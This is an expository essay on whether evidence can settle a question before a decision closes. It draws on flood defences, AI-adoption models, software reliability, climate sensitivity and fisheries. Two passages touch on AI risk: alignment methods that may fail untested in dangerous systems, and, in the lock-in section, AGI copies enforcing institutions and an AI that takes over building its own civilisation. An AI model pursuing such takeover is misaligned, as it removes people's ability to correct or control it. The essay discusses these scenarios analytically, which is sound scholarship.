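# Questions evidence can settle eventually, and questions it can settle before a decision is due

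## Answerable at all, and answerable in time

Many decisions depend on factual questions that evidence would eventually answer, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, whether a coast needs a flood barrier, or whether a new technology does more harm than good. Such a question is *resolvable in principle* if people could ever obtain evidence that would settle it. It is *resolvable in time* only if they could obtain that evidence early enough to use it in the decision. Many questions are resolvable in principle but not in time. One version of this problem in technology policy is the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to control while its effects are still hard to foresee.

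### When evidence settles a question

Evidence has settled a question well enough for a decision when further evidence could not change which option is best, even if some uncertainty remains. Suppose a barrier costs £1 billion and would prevent £4 billion of damage if the sea rises fast. On a simple comparison of expected costs, the city should build once the probability of a fast rise exceeds 25 per cent. If the present estimate is 60 per cent and further readings could lower it only to 40, the city should build either way, so the question is settled for this decision although nobody knows how far the sea will rise. If the estimate is instead 30 per cent and the next decade's readings could move it to 10 or 70, the question is still open.

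The same evidence can therefore settle a question for one decision-maker and not for another. Hermans, de Winter and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, point out that a planner who tolerates risk may need to consider only the range of sea levels in which experts have at least medium confidence, while a cautious planner should also consider less certain projections. A decision that is easy to change can also rest on less information than one that nobody can undo, according to the National Academies' *When Is the Information You Have Enough?* (2026), a guide for the heads of public agencies.

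### The timing condition

Whether evidence comes in time depends on three quantities, all counted from today. *Evidence time* (T) is how long it takes until the evidence settles the question. *Lead time* (L) is how long it takes to turn an answer into effective action. The *deadline* (D) is the date by which the action must be effective, after which the choice closes or becomes too costly to change. The evidence comes in time if

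T + L ≤ D.

For example, a coastal city may need a flood barrier that takes 8 years to build. If the sea is rising fast, the city will need a working barrier by year 20. In year 15, the sea-level record will show whether the rise is fast enough to require one. If the city waits until then to start building, it will finish in year 23, three years too late, even though the question was answerable. The last useful date for an answer is D − L, the date the barrier is needed minus the time it takes to build, which here is year 12.

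In year 12 the sea looks much as it did in year 11, and the deadline everybody has in mind is still eight years away. The National Academies warn that a point of no return can pass unnoticed in this way, and that waiting for perfect information then becomes a decision to do nothing.

Planners have only estimates of the three quantities, so the condition holds with some probability. If the record has an even chance of settling the barrier question in year 10 and will otherwise settle it in year 15, the probability that the question is resolvable in time is one half. A plan to wait for the answer fails in the other half of cases.

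London faces the same calculation over a longer period. Planning for the Thames Barrier began soon after the North Sea flood of 1953, and the barrier came into operation in 1982. The University of Southampton's research project on its eventual replacement, *Earliest detection of sea level rise accelerations to inform planning and implementation*, sets out to compare how soon scientists can detect an acceleration in sea-level rise with how long new defences take to plan and build. Detection alone could take from a few years to more than a decade, because local sea level varies so much from year to year.

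Lead times are also easy to underestimate. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, an upgraded or replacement Thames Barrier has to be working by 2070 on current projections. The agency had intended to choose the option by 2050 but now intends to do so by 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It will therefore choose without ten years of sea-level readings that could have informed the decision. For defences downstream of the barrier, the agency raised its estimate of planning time from 5 years to between 10 and 15, while the deadline for the upgrades stayed at 2040. Planning that could have started in 2035 now has to start between 2025 and 2030, and earlier still once construction time is included.

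Mistaking "we will know eventually" for "we will know in time" can delay decisions. Drawing on a June 2024 workshop with 22 scientists and policymakers in the Netherlands, Hermans and colleagues report that long-term decisions on coastal adaptation often stall while officials wait for the uncertainty to shrink, and that scientists and officials had different expectations of when it would. They advise against delaying decisions on the assumption that the key uncertainties will shrink in time. This is the judgement of experts from one country, not a measurement of how often delay does damage, but the reasoning does not depend on anything peculiar to the Dutch coast.

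### Four classes of question

The timing condition separates questions that call for quite different treatment.

| Class | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Settled in time | T + L ≤ D | The barrier question, if the record gives an answer by year 12 |
| Settled by waiting, but late | The answer comes with time, but T + L > D | The barrier question, with the answer in year 15 |
| Settled only by the event itself, or by running the risk in question | The evidence comes with the harm or commitment that it should have guided | Whether an old dam will hold against a flood larger than any on record |
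| Never settled by evidence | No evidence time exists | How much the welfare of distant generations should count |

Whether evidence can settle a question in time depends on the decision it informs. Suppose the city could protect itself with temporary flood walls that take 2 years to install. It could then wait 15 years for the record and have the walls up by year 17, which is soon enough. That wait was too long for the barrier, though the uncertainty about the sea is the same in both cases.

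When the answer would only come too late, better instruments may help. A method that read the record three years sooner would answer the barrier question by its deadline. The dam is a harder case. If the flood that tests the dam is also the flood its owners had to prepare for, T equals D, and the condition holds only when L is zero, meaning that the owners' response takes no time. They can still inspect the concrete and run calculations, but these give only indirect evidence of the dam's strength, and their value depends on how well they predict what the flood would do.

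### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Whether waiting will answer a question depends on where the evidence comes from. In *learning by waiting*, evidence arrives over time even if nobody takes the technology further, while in *learning by doing*, it comes only from building or deploying more of the technology. Two economic models of AI adoption lead to different advice because they differ on this point.

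Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new and faster-growing one. The new technology may or may not lead to a disaster, in the sense that it turns out to have widely harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. Society starts with a probability μ that a disaster lies ahead and lowers it for as long as nothing bad happens, at the rate

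dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the rate at which the disaster would arrive if there were going to be one. With λ at 10 per cent a year, for instance, ten quiet years bring an initial probability of 20 per cent down to about 8. The number of sectors that use the technology does not appear in the equation. Society learns equally fast whether it adopts a lot or a little, so it gives up no information by going slowly, and the best policy is gradual adoption that speeds up once a disaster has come to look unlikely.

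Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes that one assumption. His model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1, and if the technology is harmful, the harm comes to light with probability x. When no harm appears, the planner's probability of harm falls from μ to

μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + (1 − μ)].

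At x = 1 the planner learns the truth. At x = 0 the expression reduces to μ, so a planner who adopts nothing learns nothing, no matter how many times they wait.

A numerical case shows how much turns on this. Let full adoption bring a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4, and let the planner value the next period at 0.9 of the present one. Without any prospect of learning, she should adopt if the probability of harm is below 25 per cent. If she can withdraw the technology after a bad first period, full adoption is worthwhile up to about 39 per cent, because the first period also buys the answer. If she cannot withdraw it, full adoption pays only below about 15 per cent. Above that level she does better with a partial rollout, and at higher probabilities with none. (These figures come from the payoff equations in Gans's 2024 draft. Its printed formula for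 the reversible case has a minus sign where the equation gives a plus.)

Neither assumption holds everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman describe theirs as mostly a simplification, though they add that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before its full rollout. But they also suggest that once schools have adopted language models, it may be impossible to roll them back even if they prove to harm learning. That harm would show mainly in classrooms that had already adopted the models. Outside AI, Finon and Meunier's *Option values of low carbon technology policies* models irreversible investment in a low-carbon technology when the future carbon price is uncertain. In some cases, the prospect of better information is a reason to build fewer plants now, but in others, where the model includes learning by doing, it justifies early deployment.

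A drug trial on a few hundred patients is learning by doing, and it usually exposes far fewer people than a general release would. Learning by doing becomes a problem when revealing the harm would take about as much exposure as people are deciding whether to allow, or when even a small trial can't be reversed. Evidence time then depends on how much risk somebody is willing to run, and if nobody runs any, the answer may never come.

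### Cluelessness and the advice to gather more information

The timing condition also bears on an argument in moral philosophy about *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate grounds for judging which option has the better overall consequences, mainly because of long-run effects. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) separates a form she considers harmless from one she takes seriously.

The harmless form arises from effects that nobody could foresee. Helping an old lady across the road slightly delays other people and so changes which children they conceive. Everything those children go on to do will probably matter more than the help did. But as far as anyone can tell, helping her is no more likely to lead to an additional dictator in the twenty-second century than failing to help her. These possibilities cancel in expectation, so we can decide based on the foreseeable benefit.

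In the cases that Greaves calls complex, the long-run effects of two options do not cancel out, because there are some reasons to think that one has systematically better effects, some reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is distributing bednets against malaria. The usual calculation of the benefit counts the deaths averted among children under five. But averting those deaths also affects the size of the population for decades, and the total effect on other people may be far larger than the benefit to the children. There are reasonable arguments that a larger population is good and reasonable arguments that it is bad. Giving the two views equal weight would be arbitrary, because the arguments for them differ in kind.

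Greaves is unsure how serious this problem is. She notes that choosing a career or setting a tax rate has the same structure, and most people make such choices without feeling paralysed.

A common reply to the problem is to gather more information first. This assumes that the information will arrive before the choice is due, and the bednet example shows how unevenly that assumption holds. Researchers could learn within a few decades how birth rates respond when fewer children die. Observing how a larger population affects the world over the next two centuries will take about two centuries, but nets for this year's malaria season have to be in place this year. *From Cluelessness to Clarity*, a short forum essay, offers a more careful version of the reply for the question of whether to pause AI development. It suggests picking a direction that leaves room to switch, then adjusting when a clearer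 signal comes. That is sensible if the signal arrives while switching is still possible, which the essay takes for granted. It is also disputed whether more information would make a clueless person any less clueless, but even if it would, information that arrives after a choice has closed cannot help with that choice.

Two questions about artificial intelligence are especially hard to answer before a decision is due. One is when very capable AI will arrive, which observers can confirm only once it has. The other is whether *alignment* methods, which aim to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, will keep working when systems become dangerous. The most direct test would require building such a system and relying on the method to work.

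## How long evidence takes to settle a question

To apply the timing condition, a decision-maker needs an estimate of T, the time until the evidence settles the question. A proof that a method of inquiry will eventually find the right answer doesn't provide that estimate. For some questions, however, people can roughly calculate T. The clearest calculations concern rare failures, such as faults in aircraft software. Among questions that evidence takes a long time to settle, the best studied is how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

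### Convergence without a date

Formal learning theory uses mathematics to study which questions an inquirer can be sure of answering correctly if observations never run out. It grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly wrote a book on it, *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) introduces it with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether all ravens are black.

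A hypothesis is *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, a finite number of observations will prove it. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable, because a single white raven proves it. A hypothesis is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, a finite number of observations will disprove it. "All ravens are black" is refutable, because a single white raven disproves it, but it isn't verifiable, because the next raven could always be white. "The first raven is black" is both verifiable and refutable, which makes it *decidable*.

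The ornithologist can never prove that all ravens are black, but she can be sure of ending up with the right answer if she assumes they are all black until she sees one that isn't. If every raven she ever sees is black, she is right from the start. Otherwise she becomes right when she sees the first exception, and she stays right. A question is *decidable in the limit* if some method is sure to reach the right answer eventually and keep it. A more cautious ornithologist, who never goes beyond what she has proved, will never answer the question if all ravens are black.

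The bolder ornithologist eventually settles on the right answer, but however many black ravens she sees, she can't tell whether she already has it or has yet to meet the exception. As William James put it, in a phrase the encyclopedia quotes, "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. If the first white raven is the ten-thousandth, she will be wrong for 9,999 observations, and it could just as well be the ten-millionth.

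Some questions are decidable in the limit even though no finite set of observations could prove or disprove either answer. Suppose that either all but finitely many swans are white, or all but finitely many are black. Any finite sample fits both hypotheses, because the swans of the wrong colour might be the exceptions. An inquirer can still be sure of reaching the truth eventually if she switches hypotheses whenever more than 70 per cent of the swans she has seen are the colour the other hypothesis predicts. But if all but finitely many swans are white and the first million she sees are black, she will hold the wrong view until she has seen more than 3.3 million swans. There is no upper limit on this delay, because there could be any finite number of exceptions.

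There is also a general reason why a guarantee of this kind can't include a date. If a method is sure to succeed in the limit, it would still be sure to succeed if it were changed to give random answers for the first thousand years, because its behaviour over a finite period doesn't affect where it ends up. Wesley Salmon raised the same difficulty for Hans Reichenbach, who had defended induction by its success in the long run. Learning theorists have since added standards such as reaching the truth quickly and changing one's mind as seldom as possible. These help to choose between methods, but they don't guarantee success by any particular date.

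Most decisions don't require proof, only a probability clearly on one side of a threshold. A Bayesian, who assigns each hypothesis a probability and revises it as observations arrive, can often reach one long before she is certain. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under broad conditions, a Bayesian's starting probabilities commit her to being certain that her beliefs will eventually concentrate on the truth. But this is again a result about the limit, and how long convergence takes depends on how much the rival hypotheses differ in their predictions of what she will observe.

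Suppose that a machine fails on either 10 or 20 per cent of its runs, that she thinks the two equally likely, and that the truth is 10. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the truth, she needs on average about

ln(20) / K

runs, where K is the average amount that one run adds to the logarithm of the odds. Here K is about 0.037, so she needs about 80 runs. If the two possible rates are instead 1 and 2 per cent, K falls to 0.003 and she needs about 960. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2 per cent she needs about 9,700. No general timetable is possible, because K can be as close to zero as one likes.

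### Ruling out rare failures

These numbers grow quickly because a rare failure gives testers so little to observe. Often they observe no failures at all and have to work out what the clean record shows. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is approximately

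p = 3/n.

Say a company wants to show that its system fails on fewer than one request in a million. It needs about 3 million trials without a failure, which takes 300 days at 10,000 trials a day. If the company has to decide in 60 days, it will have completed 600,000 trials, and even with no failures it can show only that the rate is below 5 in a million. To finish on time, it would have to run 50,000 trials a day.

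The company should expect to need longer. A system whose true failure rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3 million trials without a failure. Even a system with a tenth of that failure rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. A test that allows one failure is more likely to pass a good system, but it takes about 4.7 million trials, or 474 days.

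The company can identify a bad system much sooner. If the system fails on one request in a thousand, the company will almost certainly see a failure on the first day. This is the same asymmetry as with the ravens, so T can depend on the answer. Sixty days is plenty of time to expose a very unreliable system but far too little to show that a very reliable one meets the standard.

A Bayesian analysis has the same problem. Starting from the assumption that every failure rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely gives almost exactly the same bound of 3/n. People who already have good reasons to trust the system can reach a smaller bound sooner, but that bound depends mostly on those reasons, which need support of their own. Both calculations also assume that the test conditions match the conditions of use, which is a separate difficulty for alignment methods.

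*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven. The table shows how many miles a test would need for 95 per cent confidence, and how long those miles would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| Type of failure | To show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the test cars have no failures | To measure the rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | To show that the rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is in fact 20 per cent lower (with an 80 per cent chance of detecting this) |
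|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
| Reported crashes | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The same fleet could therefore provide enough evidence to settle a question about crashes in a month, but would need centuries to settle one about deaths. For each type of failure, showing that the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers takes about 40 times the distance needed to show that it is no worse, partly because the "no worse" calculation assumes a perfect record.

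A larger fleet would cover the required miles sooner. With 10,000 cars instead of 100, the 275 million miles would take about six and a half weeks and the 11 billion miles about five years. But running 10,000 cars on public roads for five years comes close to the general release that the test was supposed to inform. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test-driving alone, and that even with simulations and other methods, some uncertainty will remain.

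For aircraft control, the required failure rates are lower still. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years, on average, to see one failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

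Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers find and repair. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs. But each remaining bug is harder to trigger than the one before, and finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

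Butler and Finelli's title is a little too sweeping, and their own calculations include an exception. Some systems receive inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check one in a tenth of a second, a failure expected after more than a million years of use would be expected after about 16 months of testing. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems are like this, since slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all. He adds that where it is possible, developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. It is therefore worth doing the calculation for each system before ruling out a test.

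Two decades earlier, the physicist Alvin Weinberg had called questions of this sort *trans-scientific*, meaning that they concern facts and can be asked of science, but science cannot answer them (*Science and Trans-Science*, 1972). His main example is the effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses showed that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that regulators accepted at the time, would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Weinberg reports that checking this directly would take about 8 billion mice at 95 per cent confidence, and 195 million at 60 per cent.

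The number is so large because the required sample grows with the square of the precision. To detect an effect 30 times smaller against the same background, an experimenter needs about 900 times as many animals. Weinberg's other figures roughly fit this rule, since he estimates that a dose some 30 times higher would take about 10 million mice. The rule also applies to the cars. If they were only 5 per cent safer than human drivers instead of 20 per cent, Kalra and Paddock's comparison of death rates would take 215 billion miles instead of 11 billion.

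Weinberg's second example is a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers of the time put at about one in 10 million per reactor per year. Testing this directly would take something like 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years. Even if none of them had an accident, the upper bound from the 3/n rule would still be 3 in 10 million. Engineers therefore test individual components and combine their failure rates into an estimate for the whole plant, but nobody can prove that they have thought of every way a reactor might fail. Butler and Finelli find a similar problem with using separately written versions of a program as backups. The system is extremely reliable if the versions fail independently, but no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

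Weinberg also applied his term to questions of value, which no experiment could answer. He accepted that a big enough experiment could answer the questions about mice and reactors, but no regulator could pay for the experiment or wait for its result.

### Climate sensitivity

With rare failures, T is long because informative events hardly ever happen. Thermometers add to the evidence about the climate every year, yet scientists have been trying for decades to estimate precisely how much it warms in response to carbon dioxide. They measure that response in two ways. *Equilibrium climate sensitivity* is the warming that would eventually follow if the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled and stayed there. The full warming would take centuries. The *transient climate response* is the warming reached after carbon dioxide has risen by 1 per cent a year for about 70 years, by which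 time it has doubled.

Estimates of equilibrium sensitivity have narrowed slowly. The fifth assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range as the Charney Report in the late 1970s, as Urban, Holden and colleagues (2014) note in *Historical and future learning about climate sensitivity*. The IPCC's sixth assessment, in 2021, gave a narrower range by combining historical temperature records with climate models and evidence about past climates. But the temperature records mainly helped to rule out low values.

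Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, were among the first to calculate how long the learning would take. They modeled the economy and the climate, with a planner who learns from each year's temperature, which also varies at random with the weather. The planner needed over 90 years on average, although many people at the time expected the main uncertainties to resolve quickly. They also found that cutting emissions slows the learning.

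A simpler model shows why. In Kelly and Tan's *Learning and Climate Feedbacks* (2013), warming in year t, measured from the preindustrial level, is

Tₜ = βTₜ₋₁ + c log₂(Mₜ/M₀) + weather,

where M is the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere, M₀ is its preindustrial amount, c is known, and β determines how much of one year's warming carries over to the next. The planner doesn't know β. Each year of data increases the precision of her estimate by T²/σ², where σ, the typical size of the random weather effect, is about 0.11°C. A year at 2°C of warming is therefore four times as informative as a year at 1°C. If she cuts emissions, the planet warms less and she learns more slowly. In this respect learning about the climate is partly learning by doing, and the warming that speeds it up is also the harm she wants to avoid.

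The model also explains why high sensitivities take longest to learn. If greenhouse gases double and stay doubled, the eventual warming is

c/(1 − β),

which rises steeply as β approaches 1. A β of 0.65 means 2.76°C of warming, and the planner has to distinguish it from about 0.77 to rule out 4.26°C. If the true value is 5°C, however, β is about 0.81, and she has to distinguish it from 0.85 to rule out 6.5°C. The difference in warming is 1.5°C in both cases, but the difference in β is only a third as large.

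Urban and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model, in which the planner also observes how much heat the oceans absorb. They estimated that data could distinguish a sensitivity of 1.5°C from 3°C by 2030, and 3°C from 4.5°C by 2040, but 4.5°C from 6°C only by 2065. They warn that these dates are optimistic because they assume measurements of the whole ocean, and pessimistic because they come from a simple model with highly aggregated data.

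All of these times get longer if the planner is uncertain about more than one thing. Leach's *The Climate Change Learning Curve* models a planner who is uncertain both about how much warming carries over from year to year and about how strongly temperature reacts to carbon. Learning can then take thousands of years, because different combinations of the two values can produce much the same temperature record. A strong reaction that fades quickly may look like a weak one that persists, so more data of the same kind do little to distinguish them.

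These results imply that precise knowledge of the sensitivity would come too late to guide climate policy. Kelly and Tan argue that good policy depends mostly on how likely the extreme values are, and that a planner can rule those out much faster. In their model, full learning, which rules out values more than 5 per cent away from the truth at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 80 years on average. Partial learning, which only rules out values at least 1.5°C above the current best estimate, takes an average of about 9 years at 99 per cent confidence and 15 at 99.9 per cent. When they add a slowly warming ocean, the averages for partial learning rise to about 16 and 24 years.

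Partial learning is faster because moderate temperatures are strong evidence against extreme sensitivities, even though they are consistent with several moderate ones. It is also nearly all the planner needs. If she could never learn, she would insure against a catastrophe by starting with emissions 38 per cent below the level she would choose if she knew the sensitivity. Because she expects to learn, she starts only 19 per cent below it. After about 16 years, her emissions are close to what they would be if she knew the sensitivity, although she still doesn't know it exactly.

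If the true sensitivity is high, however, partial learning can take 90 years or more. This has little effect on the averages because the planner initially thinks high values are unlikely.

The model starts in 2005, so its predictions can already be compared with events. In simulations with a true sensitivity of 2.76°C, the planner has ruled out the extreme values at 99.9 per cent confidence by 2015. Scientists have learned much more slowly from the actual temperature record. Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025), in *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, report that the record still does little to rule out high values. They attribute this to two factors that Kelly and Tan's model omits. Aerosol pollution has cooled the planet by an uncertain amount, which hides part of the warming from greenhouse gases, and the strength of climate feedbacks depends on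 where the warming occurs. A high true sensitivity would also have slowed the learning, but the omissions are enough reason to distrust the model's timetable of 9 to 24 years, though the distinction between partial and full learning doesn't depend on it.

Bauer and colleagues similarly distinguish warming that appears soon from warming that appears late. In their model, the upper ocean adjusts in about 10 years and the deep ocean in about 200. They treat all the main physical quantities as uncertain, including how much heat the deep ocean can hold. They choose a sensitivity, use it to generate artificial temperature and ocean data for the coming decades, and then test how well someone with only the data could recover that sensitivity.

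If the true sensitivity is 3°C, data from 2020 to 2050 reduce the uncertainty about the transient response by 65 per cent and about equilibrium sensitivity by 42 per cent. By 2100, the estimate of the transient response is within 1.5 per cent of the truth, whichever true sensitivity the researchers assume. Equilibrium sensitivity is harder to estimate, and if it is about 5°C, the central estimate in 2100 is still off by 16 per cent and the range of plausible values is 2.9°C wide.

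The difference comes from the deep ocean. Let F be the extra heating from doubled carbon dioxide, λ the rate at which the planet sheds heat as it warms, and γ the rate at which the deep ocean absorbs heat. Then, approximately,

transient response = F/(λ + γ), and equilibrium sensitivity = F/λ.

A planet is highly sensitive when λ is small, but γ then makes up most of the sum λ + γ, so the transient response hardly changes as λ falls further. With round figures of F = 4 and γ = 0.7, raising the equilibrium sensitivity from 2°C to 3°C raises the transient response by about half a degree, while raising it from 5°C to 6°C adds only about a quarter of a degree. The rest of each 1°C difference emerges over the following centuries as the deep ocean warms.

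These experiments also use the same model to generate the artificial data and to interpret them, and that model doesn't let feedbacks change as the pattern of warming changes. Bauer and colleagues expect that including such changes would slow learning. They also mention an earlier finding that uncertainty about sensitivity may grow before it shrinks, so a few years in which it holds steady or grows don't necessarily mean that evidence will never settle the question.

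T therefore depends on which part of the answer a decision requires. A carbon budget limits total emissions to keep warming below a given level. It depends mainly on the transient response, so officials who set one can expect much better evidence by the middle of the century. Officials who need to know whether the planet would eventually warm by 4°C or by 6°C may still not have an answer in 2100.

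## What sets the deadline, and what late evidence is worth

An answer in 2100 comes too late if the choice has closed by then. An appeal against a court judgment may be due within weeks, while a city can decide to build a tram line in any decade. The deadline also affects how much evidence is worth, which people can estimate without knowing exactly when the choice will close.

### What closes a choice

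An option may be lost when a physical system passes a threshold. In the western Baltic, fishing fleets caught so many cod that too few young fish replaced them, and in the early 2000s the stock tipped into a state of low productivity. According to *Tipping point realized in cod fishery*, climate change now helps keep it there. Smaller catches would probably have protected the stock before it tipped, but they may not be enough to restore it.

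Other choices close through *entrenchment*, which happens when people build around one option. A city that has spread out along its motorways could still switch to trams, but it would have to move homes and offices closer together, and each new suburb makes that more expensive. A rival can also close a choice. For example, a company that waits for more test results before filing a patent may find that a competitor has filed first. A legal deadline can close a choice overnight, although a court or legislature can sometimes extend it. The most extreme case is *lock-in*, a state that persists once it has begun and is very hard to reverse.

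The cause of a deadline affects how people can plan for it. If a law fixes the date, they can subtract the time they need to act and find the last day on which an answer would be useful. If the deadline comes from entrenchment, there is no such day, because each year of waiting makes it a little harder to change course. They have to decide how much added difficulty a better answer would justify. When the deadline depends on a rival's plans or a hidden threshold, they can only estimate the probability that the choice will still be open in a given year.

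### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

The best-known account of entrenchment is the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* summarises it as follows: while a technology is still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

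The lead time L in the timing condition grows while people wait for the answer. Suppose a technology's harms will become clear in year 10 and controls must be working by year 15. At launch, controls would take 2 years to introduce, so a regulator might expect to finish in year 12. But if every year of use adds six months to the lead time, because more businesses come to depend on the technology, controls will take 7 years by the time the harms are clear, and the regulator will finish in year 17, two years late.

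Collingridge thought it more promising to keep decisions about technology flexible or reversible than to rely on better forecasting, which he didn't expect to solve the problem. Such decisions would let people correct mistakes once they discovered them. A town unsure whether it needs more public transport can lease buses for five years instead of digging a tunnel. If few people use the buses, the town can let the lease expire.

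Just Security points out that this remedy risks coming too late. Withdrawing a product doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Flexibility also costs money, as leasing often does, and people have to pay for it before they know whether they will need it. Competition makes the remedy harder to use. Just Security describes most states as more worried about regulating AI too much than too little, partly because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. A government with that worry has a reason not to restrict a technology even while it still can.

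### Lock-in through AI

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a human can, could make institutions last indefinitely. William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

Past rulers had limited control over the future because they died and could neither determine their successors' values nor set up institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. After the arrival of AGI, a country, company or alliance that had overwhelming military power and wanted to preserve a particular constitution could align an AGI to enforce it and put that AGI in charge of the police and the army. It could keep copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster would destroy them all. If the enforcing systems changed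 as they learned, it could reload the original and check whether they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. Without a single dominant power, countries could do the same within their own borders or use AGI to enforce treaties.

MacAskill also describes ways lock-in could happen without enforcement. Digital minds might never age, and a regime might design citizens who approve of it. People might also modify their own beliefs. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of his religion, so that later evidence against it would never change his mind. If people like him held power, the lead time would in effect be infinite.

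Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a feature of society locked in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. On this definition, the outcome becomes predictable at about the same time as it becomes hard to change. MacAskill adds that no clear line separates lock-in from weaker kinds of lasting influence, which suggests a gradual deadline. But he also expects AGI to compress many of the relevant developments into years or decades, so the deadline could arrive quite suddenly.

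One objection is that very little in history has lasted. MacAskill replies that past upheaval doesn't imply future upheaval, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but still settles in a slot. The analogy shows that change can end, but the ball settles because friction slows it down, so the argument depends on whether AI would remove the main causes of social change. MacAskill gives reasons to think it could. Death and generational change might no longer replace a society's rulers and values. Once people had discovered nearly everything there is to discover, new technology would no longer disrupt their plans, and a single dominant power would have no foreign rivals.

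These are claims about technologies that nobody has built. The constitutional scheme needs an AGI that correctly interprets the founders' wishes in circumstances they never imagined, and an original copy that can judge whether it has done so. If alignment failed, the future wouldn't necessarily stay open. MacAskill thinks an AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation. He estimates that the variance in how valuable the future might be will fall by about a third this century, but this is a personal judgement, and he isn't confident that the events behind it will occur. Holden Karnofsky relies on lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names it as a weak point and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

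For most decisions, a much weaker claim is enough. A regime that lasted 200 years would take the choice away from everyone alive today, even if it eventually fell. AI could more plausibly entrench some arrangements for that long than for billions of years. However, nobody can say when the chance to choose would end, and the clearest evidence that lock-in is possible would be a society already locked in.

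### Warnings in a simulated fishery

Lakes can also have unknown deadlines, and ecologists have studied these in more detail. In *Turning back from the brink*, Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009) asked whether the statistical signs of an approaching collapse would appear early enough for managers to prevent it. They used a computer model of northern Wisconsin's sport fisheries. According to *Early Warning Signals for Critical Transitions*, the model grew out of a series of experiments on whole lakes.

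In the model, large predatory fish eat smaller fish, and the smaller fish eat the predators' young. This gives the lake two stable states. When predators are plentiful, they keep the smaller fish scarce, so enough of their own young survive. When the smaller fish are plentiful, they eat so many young predators that the predators can't recover. Ecologists call a change from one state to the other a *regime shift*.

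Either fishing or building houses on the shore can cause the shift. Anglers catch adult predators, and people who build houses remove trees that would otherwise fall into the water and give young fish somewhere to hide. Managers can reduce fishing quickly, but new trees take decades to grow.

*Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (Environmental Research Web, 2009) reports that managers could wait until 10 years into a shift caused by angling and still prevent permanent change by cutting the catch. If shoreline building was the cause, they had to start restoring the habitat at least 45 years before the shift began. The deadline for a useful answer was therefore at least 55 years earlier for shoreline building than for angling.

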